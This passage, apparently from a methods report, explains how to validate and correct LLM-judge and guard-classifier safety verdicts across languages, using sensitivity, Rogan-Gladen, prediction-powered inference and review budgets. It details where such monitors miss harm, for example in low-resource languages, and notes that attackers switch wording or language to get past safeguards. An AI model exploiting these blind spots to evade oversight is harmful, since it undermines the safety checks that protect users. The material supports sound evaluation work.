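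### Results for each language, domain and criterion

Pooled figures mostly reflect the largest group in the sample. Suppose a judge catches 360 of 400 unsafe replies in English, 56 of 80 in Swahili and 6 of 20 in Amharic. Its pooled sensitivity is 84%, but its sensitivity in Amharic is 30%.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* found that 23 of 33 papers had checked their judge against people or known answers in at least one language, but some of these checks left out the languages where they would have been most useful. Mendonca and colleagues built a dialogue judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Dinh and colleagues reported a single correlation of 0.948 with expert grades for English and German together, which can't show whether the judge was worse in German.

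Ochieng and colleagues published separate results for each community. Five LLM judges scored the stories for cultural fit on the same 0 to 100 scale as the community members. The table shows the range across the judges.

| Community | Agreement between people | Correlation between judges and people | Judges' average score minus people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
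| Hausa (Nigeria) | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 0.33 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 0.63 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |

Correlation and average difference measure different kinds of error. GPT-5.5's average score for the AmaXhosa stories matched the human raters' average, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with theirs, so it was often wrong about individual stories. For Xichangana, the judges' scores correlated moderately with the human scores, but the judges gave more than 60 to stories that the human raters scored at 24.5 on average. With a pass mark of 50, the judges would have approved many stories that the community considered poor.

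Only two people scored the AmaXhosa stories, while six scored the Luo stories. An average of two scores is less reliable, but that can explain only a small part of the gap in correlation because the two people agreed fairly well. All the stories from both groups were in English, so the gap probably has more to do with knowledge of the culture than with ability to read the language.

Studies should also report results separately for each criterion. Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ratings of emotional support for young queer people. The ten criteria included one on which every model did well and four on which every model failed.

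For each combination of language, domain and criterion, a useful report contains the following:

| What to report | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes, both as raw counts and weighted | How many labels support each figure |
| Sensitivity and specificity, with their margins of error | How often the judge misses harm or raises a false alarm |
| The same figures for annotators who were left out in turn | How far the judge is from a qualified person |
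| Raw agreement and kappa or alpha, for judge and people and between people | Whether agreement exceeds chance, and how reliable the labels are |
| The number of tied replies and blocked verdicts | How much the results depend on the treatment of difficult cases |
| For graded scores, the correlation and the average difference | Whether the judge ranks replies well and whether it is too lenient or strict |

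Five languages, three domains and four criteria make 60 combinations. Having 50 unsafe replies for each would mean 3,000 in total, although one reply can serve several criteria. Few projects can collect that many. The rest can start with the combinations that the safety decision depends on and state clearly that the others are unchecked.

### Checks that need no human labels

Some inexpensive checks are worth running before paying for human labels. The evaluator can run the judge twice on the same replies, change the order of the options in the prompt, or compare the judge's verdicts on a reply and on a translation of that reply.

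These checks can prove that a judge makes mistakes. If it labels a reply safe in one run and unsafe in the next, one of the verdicts must be wrong. So if two runs give different yes-or-no verdicts on 20% of the replies, their average error rate is at least 10%, whatever the correct labels are. That may be enough to reject the judge.

The order in which responses are presented can have a large effect on how an LLM judge ranks them. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings*, Devine had GPT-4 rank the same sets of seven responses five times in shuffled order. Only 8.4% of the top-ranked responses kept the same rank in all five trials.

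Conflicting verdicts on translated copies are weaker evidence of judge error, because translation can change the meaning so that both verdicts are correct. A bilingual person needs to check a sample of the pairs before anyone counts the conflicts as errors.

Passing all these checks doesn't show that the judge is accurate, because it can repeat the same mistake every time. Ochieng and colleagues had a judge and people mark the passages that showed a story's connection to the culture. They measured the overlap with F1 scores, where 1 means the marked passages were identical. The average score was 0.78 between runs of the judge and 0.42 between pairs of people. It was only 0.09 between the judge and the people when both the words and the category had to match.

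That last figure exaggerates the disagreement, because the judge tended to mark whole sentences where people marked short phrases. The figure rose to 0.22 when a match required an overlap of more than half of the words in the shorter passage, and to 0.46 when only the category had to match.

The judge was equally repeatable on the Luo and AmaXhosa stories, with an F1 score of 0.81 for both. But the judges' overall scores followed people's scores closely for the Luo stories and barely at all for the AmaXhosa ones. An evaluator with only the repeat runs would have had no reason to trust the judge less on the AmaXhosa stories.

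## Correcting the reported rate and stating its uncertainty

An evaluator who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can use them to correct the unsafe rate it reports. Suppose a developer tests a model on 5,000 prompts in English and 5,000 in another language, X. In English, 15% of the replies are truly unsafe, and in X, 20% are. The judge's specificity is 0.97 in both languages, but its sensitivity drops from 0.90 in English to 0.60 in X. These numbers are invented, but a sensitivity of 0.60 is not unusually low. The judge in the multinational exercise had a lower sensitivity than that in Japanese.

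### How errors change the reported rate

The judge's unsafe rate has two parts, the unsafe replies that it catches and the safe replies that it flags by mistake:

judged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

| | English | Language X |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate | 15% | 20% |
| Unsafe replies caught | 0.15 × 0.90 = 13.5% | 0.20 × 0.60 = 12.0% |
| False alarms | 0.85 × 0.03 = 2.6% | 0.80 × 0.03 = 2.4% |
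| Judged unsafe rate | 16.1% | 14.4% |

The model looks safer in X, although it is less safe there. Testing more replies doesn't correct this. With 5,000 replies in each language, the difference between the two judged rates is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02), but in the wrong direction. The usual 95% interval for the judged rate in X runs from 13.4% to 15.4%, well below the true 20%.

A judge's errors can also push the reported rate up. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that an imperfect judge overstates the rate when the true rate is low and understates it when the true rate is high. The two kinds of error cancel at one true rate, which is 23% for this judge in English and 7% in X. The judge therefore slightly overstates the English rate, which is 15%, and understates the rate in X, which is far above 7%.

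High agreement with people limits this error only loosely. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that a judge agreeing with people on a share r of the replies can misstate the rate by as much as 1 − r in either direction. In X, the judge agrees with people 89.6% of the time, so its rate could be off by up to 10.4 percentage points, and the actual error is 5.6 points.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

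Solving the same equation for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for working out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J, which is 0.87 in English and 0.57 in X. The correction recovers the true rate in both languages:

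- English: (0.1605 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.87 = 0.15
- Language X: (0.144 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.57 = 0.20

The judge would flag 3% of replies in X if all of them were safe and 60% if all of them were unsafe, so the judged rate must fall between 3% and 60%. The formula subtracts the 3% false-alarm rate and then divides by J, which is 0.57 here, to convert that range back to 0% to 100%. If J is zero, the judged rate is the same whatever the true rate is, and no correction is possible.

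The correction has to use the error rates for X. Correcting X's judged rate with the English sensitivity gives 0.114 / 0.87, or 13.1%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 14.4%.

The method extends to more than two labels, such as refused, harmful and deflected. The evaluator then needs to estimate how often the judge gives each verdict for each true label. With three labels, there are six error rates to estimate instead of two, and each true label needs enough human-labelled examples. Lee and colleagues suggest merging labels that rarely occur.

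### Why a small J makes the estimate uncertain

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of replies labelled by both people and the judge. Suppose people label 200 random replies in X and find 40 unsafe ones, of which the judge caught 24. Its estimated sensitivity is 0.60, but with only 40 unsafe replies, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.75. The corrected rate would be 0.114 / 0.42, or 27%, at the low end of that range and 0.114 / 0.72, or 16%, at the high end.

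That range allows only for uncertainty about sensitivity. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance that includes all three sources of sampling error:

variance = [p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the judged rate, θ the corrected rate and N the number of judged replies. Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled replies that people called unsafe and safe. For X, the three terms in the brackets are:

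| Source of uncertainty | Contribution |
|---|---|
| The 5,000 judged replies | 0.000025 |
| Specificity, from 160 safe replies | 0.000116 |
| Sensitivity, from 40 unsafe replies | 0.000240 |

They add up to 0.000381. Dividing by J² (0.325) gives a variance of 0.00117, or a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 13% to 27%. The sensitivity estimate accounts for more than 60% of the variance and the 5,000 judged replies for about 6%, so running the judge on another million replies would barely narrow the interval.

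The formula divides by J², so a weak judge makes the result much less certain. The table holds the true rate fixed at 20%, the specificity at 0.97 and the number of human labels at 200.

| Sensitivity | J | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.87 | ±3.5 points |
| 0.60 | 0.57 | ±6.7 points |
| 0.30 | 0.27 | ±13.4 points |
| 0.15 | 0.12 | ±26.0 points |

An evaluator could also ignore the judge and report that 40 of the 200 labelled replies were unsafe. The margin of error would be ±5.5 percentage points, narrower than the ±6.7 points for the judge's corrected rate in X.

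Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than human labels alone, assuming a random calibration set and an unlimited number of judged replies. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to be more precise at even one true rate. At 90%, it is more precise only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%, and at 95%, only between 6% and 94%. For a model that gives unsafe replies 2% of the time, even a judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity would give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone.

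None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of replies, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. The correction removed nearly all of the bias in GPT-4.1-mini's Chatbot Arena results, and the 95% intervals contained the true value 95–99% of the time. However, the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, so they were not very informative.

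### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen method uses the human labels only to measure the judge's error rates. It makes no use of the fact that 20% of the labelled replies in X were unsafe, which is itself an estimate of the true rate. A newer method, prediction-powered inference, uses both kinds of information. It takes the judged rate on all the replies and subtracts the judge's average error on the calibration set:

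estimate = judged rate − (judge's rate on the calibration set − human rate on the calibration set)

In X, people found 40 unsafe replies among the 200. The judge flagged 29, 24 correctly and 5 wrongly. Its average error is therefore (29 − 40) / 200, or −5.5 percentage points. Subtracting that from the judged rate of 14.4% gives a corrected rate of 19.9%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance, which can be written as:

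variance = p(1 − p)/N + (D − B²)/m

D is the share of replies on which the judge and people disagree, B is the judge's average error and m is the number of human labels. In X, D is 0.104, B is −0.056 and m is 200, so the variance is 0.000025 + 0.101/200, or 0.00053, and the margin of error is ±4.5 points. Reaching that precision with human labels alone would take about 300 labels instead of 200.

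| Method, with 200 labels in X | Estimate | 95% interval | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged rate, uncorrected | 14.4% | 13.4–15.4% | None, because the interval is in the wrong place |
| Human labels alone | 20% | 14.5–25.5% | 200 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 20% | 13.3–26.7% | About 140 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 20% | 15.5–24.5% | About 300 |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | 20% | 15.7–24.3% | About 340 |

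Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator whenever the labelled replies are a random sample of those being judged.

The basic method can still do worse than human labels alone when harm is rare. If only 1% of the replies in X were unsafe, the judge's false alarms would outnumber the unsafe replies by about three to one. They would add so much noise that combining the judge with 200 human labels would give a less precise estimate than 60 human labels alone.

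The tuned version in the last row of the table avoids this. It starts from the human rate on the calibration set and adds a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's rate on all the replies and its rate on the calibration set. A λ of 1 gives the same result as the basic method, and a λ of 0 gives the human rate alone. The best value in X is about 0.7 at a true rate of 20% but only about 0.16 at 1%, where the judge should get little weight. The evaluator estimates λ from the data.

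### How many labels a judge can save

No unbiased method can gain much more precision from the judge in X. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when such a method combines a random sample of human labels with a judge's yes-or-no verdicts, it can increase the effective number of labels by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In X, r² is 0.42 and the maximum factor is 1.7, so the 200 labels can give an estimate no more precise than about 350 labels would give alone, however many replies the judge grades. In English, r² is 0.72 and the maximum factor is 3.5.

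The paper's better-known result, that a judge can't save more than half of the labels, also assumes that the judge's agreement with people is at least 50% and no higher than the tested model's own score. In a safety test, that score is the share of safe replies. The condition doesn't hold in English or X. In X, the judge agrees with people on 89.6% of the replies, but only 80% of them are safe. The condition does hold in both languages if only 1% of replies are unsafe, because the judge then agrees with people about 97% of the time, which is below the 99% of replies that are safe.

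At low rates of harm, the general cap falls well below two. The table applies it to the judge's error rates in each language.

| True unsafe rate | Most that the English labels can be multiplied by | Most that the labels in X can be multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 1.3 | 1.1 |

A judge therefore saves the fewest labels when a model rarely gives unsafe replies, which is the kind of model developers most hope to release. In X, a judge that looks fairly good would save less than a tenth of the labels when the true rate of unsafe replies is 1%.

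Experiments with real judges gave similar results. On a general-knowledge test and on Zheng and colleagues' chatbot questions, the cap stayed below two except when leading models graded a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Earlier studies that used prediction-powered inference rarely gained more than 50%.

A judge that gives a probability instead of a yes or no provides more information, and in one test this raised the multiplier slightly above two for a model a little weaker than the judge. The multiplier can also be larger when judging is much easier than the task. That may be true of recognising a refusal in English, but it is less likely when the judge struggles to read the language.

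### Comparing two languages

Correcting both rates may not show clearly which language is less safe. Suppose the evaluator also has 200 labels in English and uses basic prediction-powered inference in both languages. The corrected rate is 15% ± 3.0 points in English and 20% ± 4.5 points in X. The difference is 5 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 10.4, which includes zero.

The labels correct the false conclusion that the model is safer in X, but there are not quite enough of them to show that it is less safe. With 400 labels in each language, the interval would be about 1 to 9 points, enough to show a difference. If both languages use the same prompts, the evaluator can often narrow the interval further by comparing replies prompt by prompt, since some prompts draw unsafe replies in any language.

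### Reusing error rates for another model

Labels are expensive, so an evaluator may want to reuse them when a new version of the model comes out. Suppose the new version gives unsafe replies in X only 5% of the time, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judged rate is then 5.9%. The Rogan-Gladen formula with the old error rates gives the correct 5%. Prediction-powered inference with the old average error gives 11.5%, because the judge's average error changes with the share of replies that are unsafe.

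Lee and colleagues therefore prefer Rogan-Gladen when the calibration set and the new replies may contain different shares of unsafe replies. But they assume that the judge catches the same share of unsafe replies in both, and acknowledge that differences in length or style could make this assumption false.

The Japanese results from the multinational exercise show how this could affect a safety decision. The judge flagged 2.8% of Model 2's replies and raised no false alarms. Correcting that figure with the judge's 51% sensitivity on Model 1 gives 5.4%, but the annotators judged 7.5% of the replies unacceptable. That was only 30 replies, so the judge's apparently lower sensitivity on Model 2 could be due to chance. Even so, an evaluator with a 6% limit on unacceptable replies would have passed the model based on the corrected rate.

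In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a much larger failure. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. On the biology questions, J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and it rejected well under half of each model's wrong answers.

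Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The estimates of that difference were very different:

| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with each model's own error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, with each model's own labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

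The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with shared error rates more than doubled the mistake. The corrected interval was far from zero, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt the sign. Using each model's own error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated the difference so much that its interval excluded the true value.

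A statistical test may not reveal the problem in advance. On maths questions, J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference that could have been due to chance. The two models were almost equally accurate, yet the correction with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen (interval −15.6 to −3.0). Fiedler therefore treats a clear difference in J as a reason not to share error rates, but doesn't take the lack of one as proof that sharing is safe.

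Switching to prediction-powered inference doesn't solve this problem. If the only labels come from another model, the method has to divide by J to give an unbiased estimate, and Fiedler shows that this makes it identical to the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

### Reusing error rates for another language

Fiedler compared models, not languages. Applying the result to languages is an inference, and none of the studies discussed here has directly tested what happens when an evaluator corrects safety verdicts in one language with error rates from another. The algebra is the same for any two groups of replies, though. When the evaluator borrows error rates, the corrected rate is wrong by:

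[true rate × (own sensitivity − borrowed sensitivity) − (1 − true rate) × (own specificity − borrowed specificity)] / borrowed J

Using English error rates for X shifts the result by 0.20 × (0.60 − 0.90) / 0.87, or −6.9 points, which is why it was 13.1% instead of 20%.

The inference therefore depends on whether error rates differ between languages, and several studies suggest that they do. In the test by Akinode and colleagues, the judge agreed with native speakers about 80% of the time in Swahili but less than 60% in Igbo. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) checked a guard model, Qwen Guard, on 50 harmful prompts per language. The model matched the human labels in 100% of cases in Korean, 86% in Bengali and Telugu, and 70% in Swahili. The annotators read the replies machine-translated into Korean, so some of the mismatches may be translation errors. Both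 studies report overall agreement, which can differ between languages even when sensitivity and specificity don't, because the mix of replies differs.

When harm is rare, a small difference in specificity matters more than a large one in sensitivity. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety classifier in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. The classifier wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless English texts and 4.3% of harmless Ukrainian ones, though the two intervals overlapped. Suppose those rates are exact, 1% of Ukrainian texts are harmful, and the classifier catches 88.6% of harmful texts in both languages, as it did in English. Correcting the Ukrainian rate with the English error rates would then give 4.4%, more than four times the true rate. Using error rates measured in another language can therefore make a language look less safe than it is, as well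 as safer.

*Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026) proposes a way to correct judges' scores across languages without human labels. Six judges scored the same work by coding agents, with prompts in eight languages. On a 100-point scale, GPT-4o scored the work an average of 36 points higher than GPT-5.4 did in English, but 11 points lower in Spanish. The method estimates how far each judge's scores in a language differ from what its general level and the other judges' scores would predict, then removes that difference. On a separate set of preference questions in seven languages, it raised the judges' agreement with human choices from 68.7% to 76.6%.

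The method can't detect an error that all the judges share. Mahmood and colleagues point out that if every judge scored Swahili five points too low, the correction would leave the scores unchanged. A shared error is the main worry for a safety test in a low-resource language, and detecting it requires human labels or some other trusted reference.

An evaluator who has no labels in X can still report what the true rate would be under different assumptions. With a judged rate of 14.4% and a specificity of 0.97, a sensitivity of 0.90 implies a true rate of 13% and a sensitivity of 0.40 implies 31%. If the decision would be the same at both ends of that range, the evaluator may not need labels; otherwise, they are worth paying for.

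### What to state with the result

A corrected rate is hard to interpret without the method and the source of the labels. For X, a clear statement would be:

- The judge flagged 14.4% of 5,000 replies.
- After correction by prediction-powered inference, the unsafe rate is about 20%, with a 95% interval from 15.5% to 24.5%.
- The correction uses 200 human labels on randomly chosen replies from the same model in X.
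- In those labels, the judge's sensitivity was 0.60 (0.45 to 0.75), its specificity was 0.97 (0.93 to 0.99) and J was 0.57 (0.42 to 0.72).

Fiedler also recommends saying which kinds of randomness the interval covers. The interval above covers the choice of replies for the test and for labelling. It doesn't cover mistakes in the human labels, since both corrections treat those labels as the truth. If annotators who speak X overlook a fifth of the unsafe replies, the corrected rate will be too low by about that proportion, and the interval won't reflect this error. It also doesn't cover the difference between the test prompts and what people will ask in X.

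When J is low or the error rates seem unstable, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable number. With the 200 labels in X, for example, the evaluator could say that the unsafe rate is probably above 15%, but not that it is below 20%.

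## Deciding whether the verdicts can support a safety claim

The accuracy a judge needs depends on the decision its verdicts will inform. For example, a judge may be accurate enough to pick the safer of two chatbots but still far too weak to show that either one is safe. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's national AI evaluation institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to start by asking who will use the results and which results would change what happens next.

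### Four uses of a judge

| Use | Most damaging error | Evidence that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Leniency towards one model | Human labels on each model's replies that show similar error rates, or a human ranking in the same order |
| Tracking one model over time | A change in the judge's error rates between measurements | The same judge and rubric throughout, with new human labels for each version of the model |
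| Estimating a harm rate | Misses and false alarms that don't cancel out | Human labels on a random sample of the same model's replies in the same language |
| Clearing a system for release | Missed harm | An upper limit on the harm that the judge passed, from human review |

Judge error matters least for rankings, because mistakes that affect every model equally leave the order unchanged. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* cites a translation study by Lu and colleagues in which judges had 83–88% accuracy when comparing pairs of systems but only 51–55% when comparing pairs of individual translations. Rankings go wrong when the judge favours one model, and LLM judges tend to overrate their own text. This risk is greater in languages that only a few models support, because the judge is more likely to be the model being tested.

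When tracking a model over time, evaluators need to keep the judge fixed. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, recommends using the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders in every comparison. But even a fixed judge's error rates can change when the tested model changes. Suppose 4% of a chatbot's replies are unsafe both before and after an update, but the new version opens more of those unsafe replies with a warning. If the warnings lower the judge's sensitivity from 60% to 40%, the share of replies it correctly flags falls from 2.4% to 1.6%, and the update seems to have cut unsafe replies by a third.

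An evaluator needs to correct the harm rate for the judge's false positives and false negatives, and report it with an uncertainty interval. If the limit is 2% and the interval runs from 0.8% to 2.6%, the evaluator hasn't shown that the model meets the limit.

For a release decision, misses usually matter more than false alarms, because a missed failure may reach a user while a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) distinguishes failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall from those that evaluators can assess by comparison, for example with an earlier version or with human performance. Evidence that a judge ranks models well may be enough for a comparison, but it does little to show whether an unacceptable failure ever occurs.

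### Rare and severe harm

Suppose qualified people review 300 randomly chosen replies that the judge passed and find none harmful. If a share p of all passed replies were harmful, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the 95% upper bound on the harmful share of passed replies is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of reviews gives nearly the same answer.

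| Passed replies reviewed, none harmful | Upper bound | Harmful replies this allows per million passed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If a service sends five million passed replies a month, 300 clean reviews are compatible with nearly 50,000 harmful replies a month. The true number may be zero, but 300 reviews aren't enough to establish that. An upper bound of 1% on the rate of harmful replies might be acceptable for needless rudeness, but not for drug doses that could kill someone. At two minutes per reply, 300 reviews take ten hours and 30,000 take 1,000 hours.

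The bound gets weaker in several common situations. If the reviewers find one harmful reply among the 300, it rises to about 1.6%. If they recognise only 80% of harmful replies, 300 clean reviews give a bound of 1.2%. If the 300 replies are split evenly between ten languages, the bound for each language is 9.5%.

The judge doesn't tighten this bound. A random sample of 300 from all the replies, taken without a judge, would also give a bound of 1% if none were harmful. To get a tighter bound, the evaluator needs to know the judge's sensitivity. Suppose the judge flags 1,000 of a million replies and people confirm that 200 of them are harmful. If its sensitivity is at least 80%, it should have missed no more than about 50. That is a much stronger claim than the "fewer than 10,000" that the 1% bound supports.

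The hard part is proving the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful replies it catches. If the judge catches all of 14 randomly chosen harmful replies, its sensitivity is at least 80% with 95% confidence. But if only 250 replies in a million are harmful, people would have to read about 56,000 random replies to find 14 harmful ones.

Evaluators usually measure sensitivity on replies to prompts written to provoke harm. The judge may do better or worse on harm that arises in ordinary use, so the result applies only to the kinds of harm in the test.

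For severe harm, testing dangerous requests directly is often more informative. If people read the replies to 1,000 such requests in Hausa and find none harmful, the upper bound on the rate of harmful replies is 0.3% of dangerous requests. If one in 10,000 real requests is dangerous, that means fewer than one harmful reply in about three million requests. The calculation assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, but a determined attacker will keep trying different wordings until one works.

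### Dividing the work between the judge and people

A judge is most useful when it decides which replies people read first. People can review everything it flags, everything borderline and a random share of what it passes. Borderline replies include those on which two runs or two judges disagree, and those that the judge refuses to grade. Here is an invented example with 100,000 replies:

| Group | Replies | Reviewed by people | Harmful replies found | Estimated harmful replies in the group |
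|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,500 | 1,500 | 900 | 900 |
| Borderline | 500 | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Passed | 98,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 196 |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,000 | 1,002 | 1,196 |

The estimated harm rate is 1.2%. All of the sampling uncertainty comes from the passed replies, where the two harmful ones could represent about 24 to 706 harmful replies. The overall rate is therefore between 1.0% and 1.7%.

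The 1,000 random reviews are worth keeping even if the team is short of money and they turned up only two harmful replies, because only they can reveal what the judge missed. Without them, the team would know that at least 1% of replies were harmful but would have no upper limit on that rate. Mixing the three groups before the review prevents the reviewers from guessing which replies the judge flagged.

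A simple program can check some criteria without an LLM judge or a person, such as whether a reply contains a customer's email address. Singapore AISI suggests rule-based checks for objective criteria and LLM judges for more subjective ones.

### When to drop the judge

A judge's verdicts shouldn't count as evidence for a safety claim in any of these cases:

- Its Youden's J in the language could plausibly be zero.
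- The human labels alone give a narrower interval than the corrected rate does.
- The random reviews find more harm among the passed replies than the decision allows.
- It keeps missing one kind of severe harm, and a revised prompt doesn't fix this on new replies.

An LLM judge is also unnecessary when people can label every reply at a reasonable cost. Labelling a test of 400 replies might take them two working days.

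Developers can keep using a judge after dropping it from the safety claim. A judge that catches 30% of harmful replies can still find problems for them to fix, as long as nobody treats the replies it passes as safe.

### When to repeat the validation

| What has changed | What to check |
|---|---|
| The judge's version, prompt or rubric | Run the new setup on the replies that people have already labelled. Label new ones if the team used the old ones to tune the prompt. |
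| The tested model | Label a random sample of the new model's replies. |
| The language or dialect | Check the prompts and the annotation guide, then collect labels from people who know that language or dialect. |
| The topic or the type of attack | Collect labels from people with the relevant expertise. |
| Nothing known | Review a new random sample of passed replies at regular intervals. |

A new judge is the easiest change to check, because the human labels describe the replies and remain valid whichever model grades them. Checking a new version of the tested model takes more work, because its replies have no human labels yet.

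A provider may also change a model without announcing it. Evaluators can detect this by regularly running the judge on the same set of replies. If many more verdicts change than usual between runs, the judge has probably changed.

According to Singapore AISI, testing before release can help set the schedule for later checks and the results that should trigger action. In the example above, people found two harmful replies among 1,000 that the judge had passed. If the true rate is still 0.2%, the chance of finding six or more in another 1,000 passed replies is less than 2%, so six would be a reasonable trigger for an investigation.

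### How far published studies fall short

Researchers often skip these checks. Of the 33 multilingual papers reviewed in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings*, 23 checked the judge against human judgments or known answers in at least one language, two measured only its consistency, and eight did not check it at all.

Three of those eight used judges in low-resource languages. One graded the Yoruba answers. Another graded Nepali text with GPT-4o alone and justified this by citing earlier work on such models' multilingual abilities. The third treated a judge's preferences as correct in 18 languages, including Telugu and Swahili.

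Two of the other five papers graded Arabic text, and one of these relied on GPT-4's agreement with people on the English version of the same test. The remaining three graded responses to hate speech in English, Spanish, Basque and Italian. The survey's safety and toxicity category contains only four papers, including these three, so only one of the four checked its judge.

The survey shows that a published result in a low-resource language may rest on a judge that nobody has tested in that language. It can't show how AI companies check their judges, because it covers papers from a single archive, up to November 2025, and few of them were about whether to release a product.

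The survey ends with a checklist for authors and reviewers. Its main questions are:

- Would a method without an LLM work as well or better, and did the researchers use one alongside the judge?
- Did they consider the risks of using a judge in their field, and did they use more than one judge?
- Which languages did they apply the judge to, how well-resourced are those languages, and in which ones did they check the judge?
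- Did they give a measure of statistical uncertainty for each language?
- Did people evaluate at least some of the outputs in every language, and did the researchers allow for disagreement between them?
- Did they document the annotators' qualifications, pay and conflicts of interest?

These questions would have exposed most of the gaps the survey found. They are not enough for a safety claim, though, because the checklist doesn't require a sensitivity figure, a minimum number of labels or a new check when the judge or the tested model changes. A study could satisfy every item with 50 labelled replies per language, two of them harmful.

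### Official and industry guidance

The clearest call for checks in each language comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as well as cyberattacks, recommends validating LLM judges separately for each language and cultural context before relying on them. It also recommends having people with both native fluency and technical expertise design and grade the tests, and reporting results by language, type of harm and disagreement between raters instead of as a single overall score.

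The Forum accepts that nobody can test all of the world's more than 7,000 languages in depth. It suggests full coverage for priority languages, basic coverage for others, and a minimum level of safety for low-resource languages. It recommends covering more languages when testing attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, because an attacker can choose any language, including one that few ordinary users speak.

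The government institutes' guidance is more detailed about methods but less relevant to safety tests in many languages. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare a judge's verdicts with people's on a representative sample, check the judge for bias and log its verdicts. For risk assessments, it suggests worst-case statistics instead of averages. But the guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do and excludes tests of safeguards, including whether a model refuses harmful requests. It also doesn't specifically call for checking the judge separately in each language.

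The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on automated tests in January 2026. In its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST says that such tests can't meet every objective but may be particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short.

Neither the Forum nor the network sets a minimum sensitivity or a minimum number of human labels. The right figures depend on the harm and the number of users, but without minimums, an evaluator can follow either document and still have too little evidence for a release decision.

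### Whether imperfect coverage is better than none

The best argument for using an unvalidated judge is that the alternative is often no test at all. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and the research organisation RAND points out that expert grading is slow and expensive. Even a poor judge finds harmful replies much faster than random reading. If 1% of 100,000 replies are harmful, a judge with 50% sensitivity flags about 500 of the 1,000 harmful ones, while a person who reads 300 random replies would find about three.

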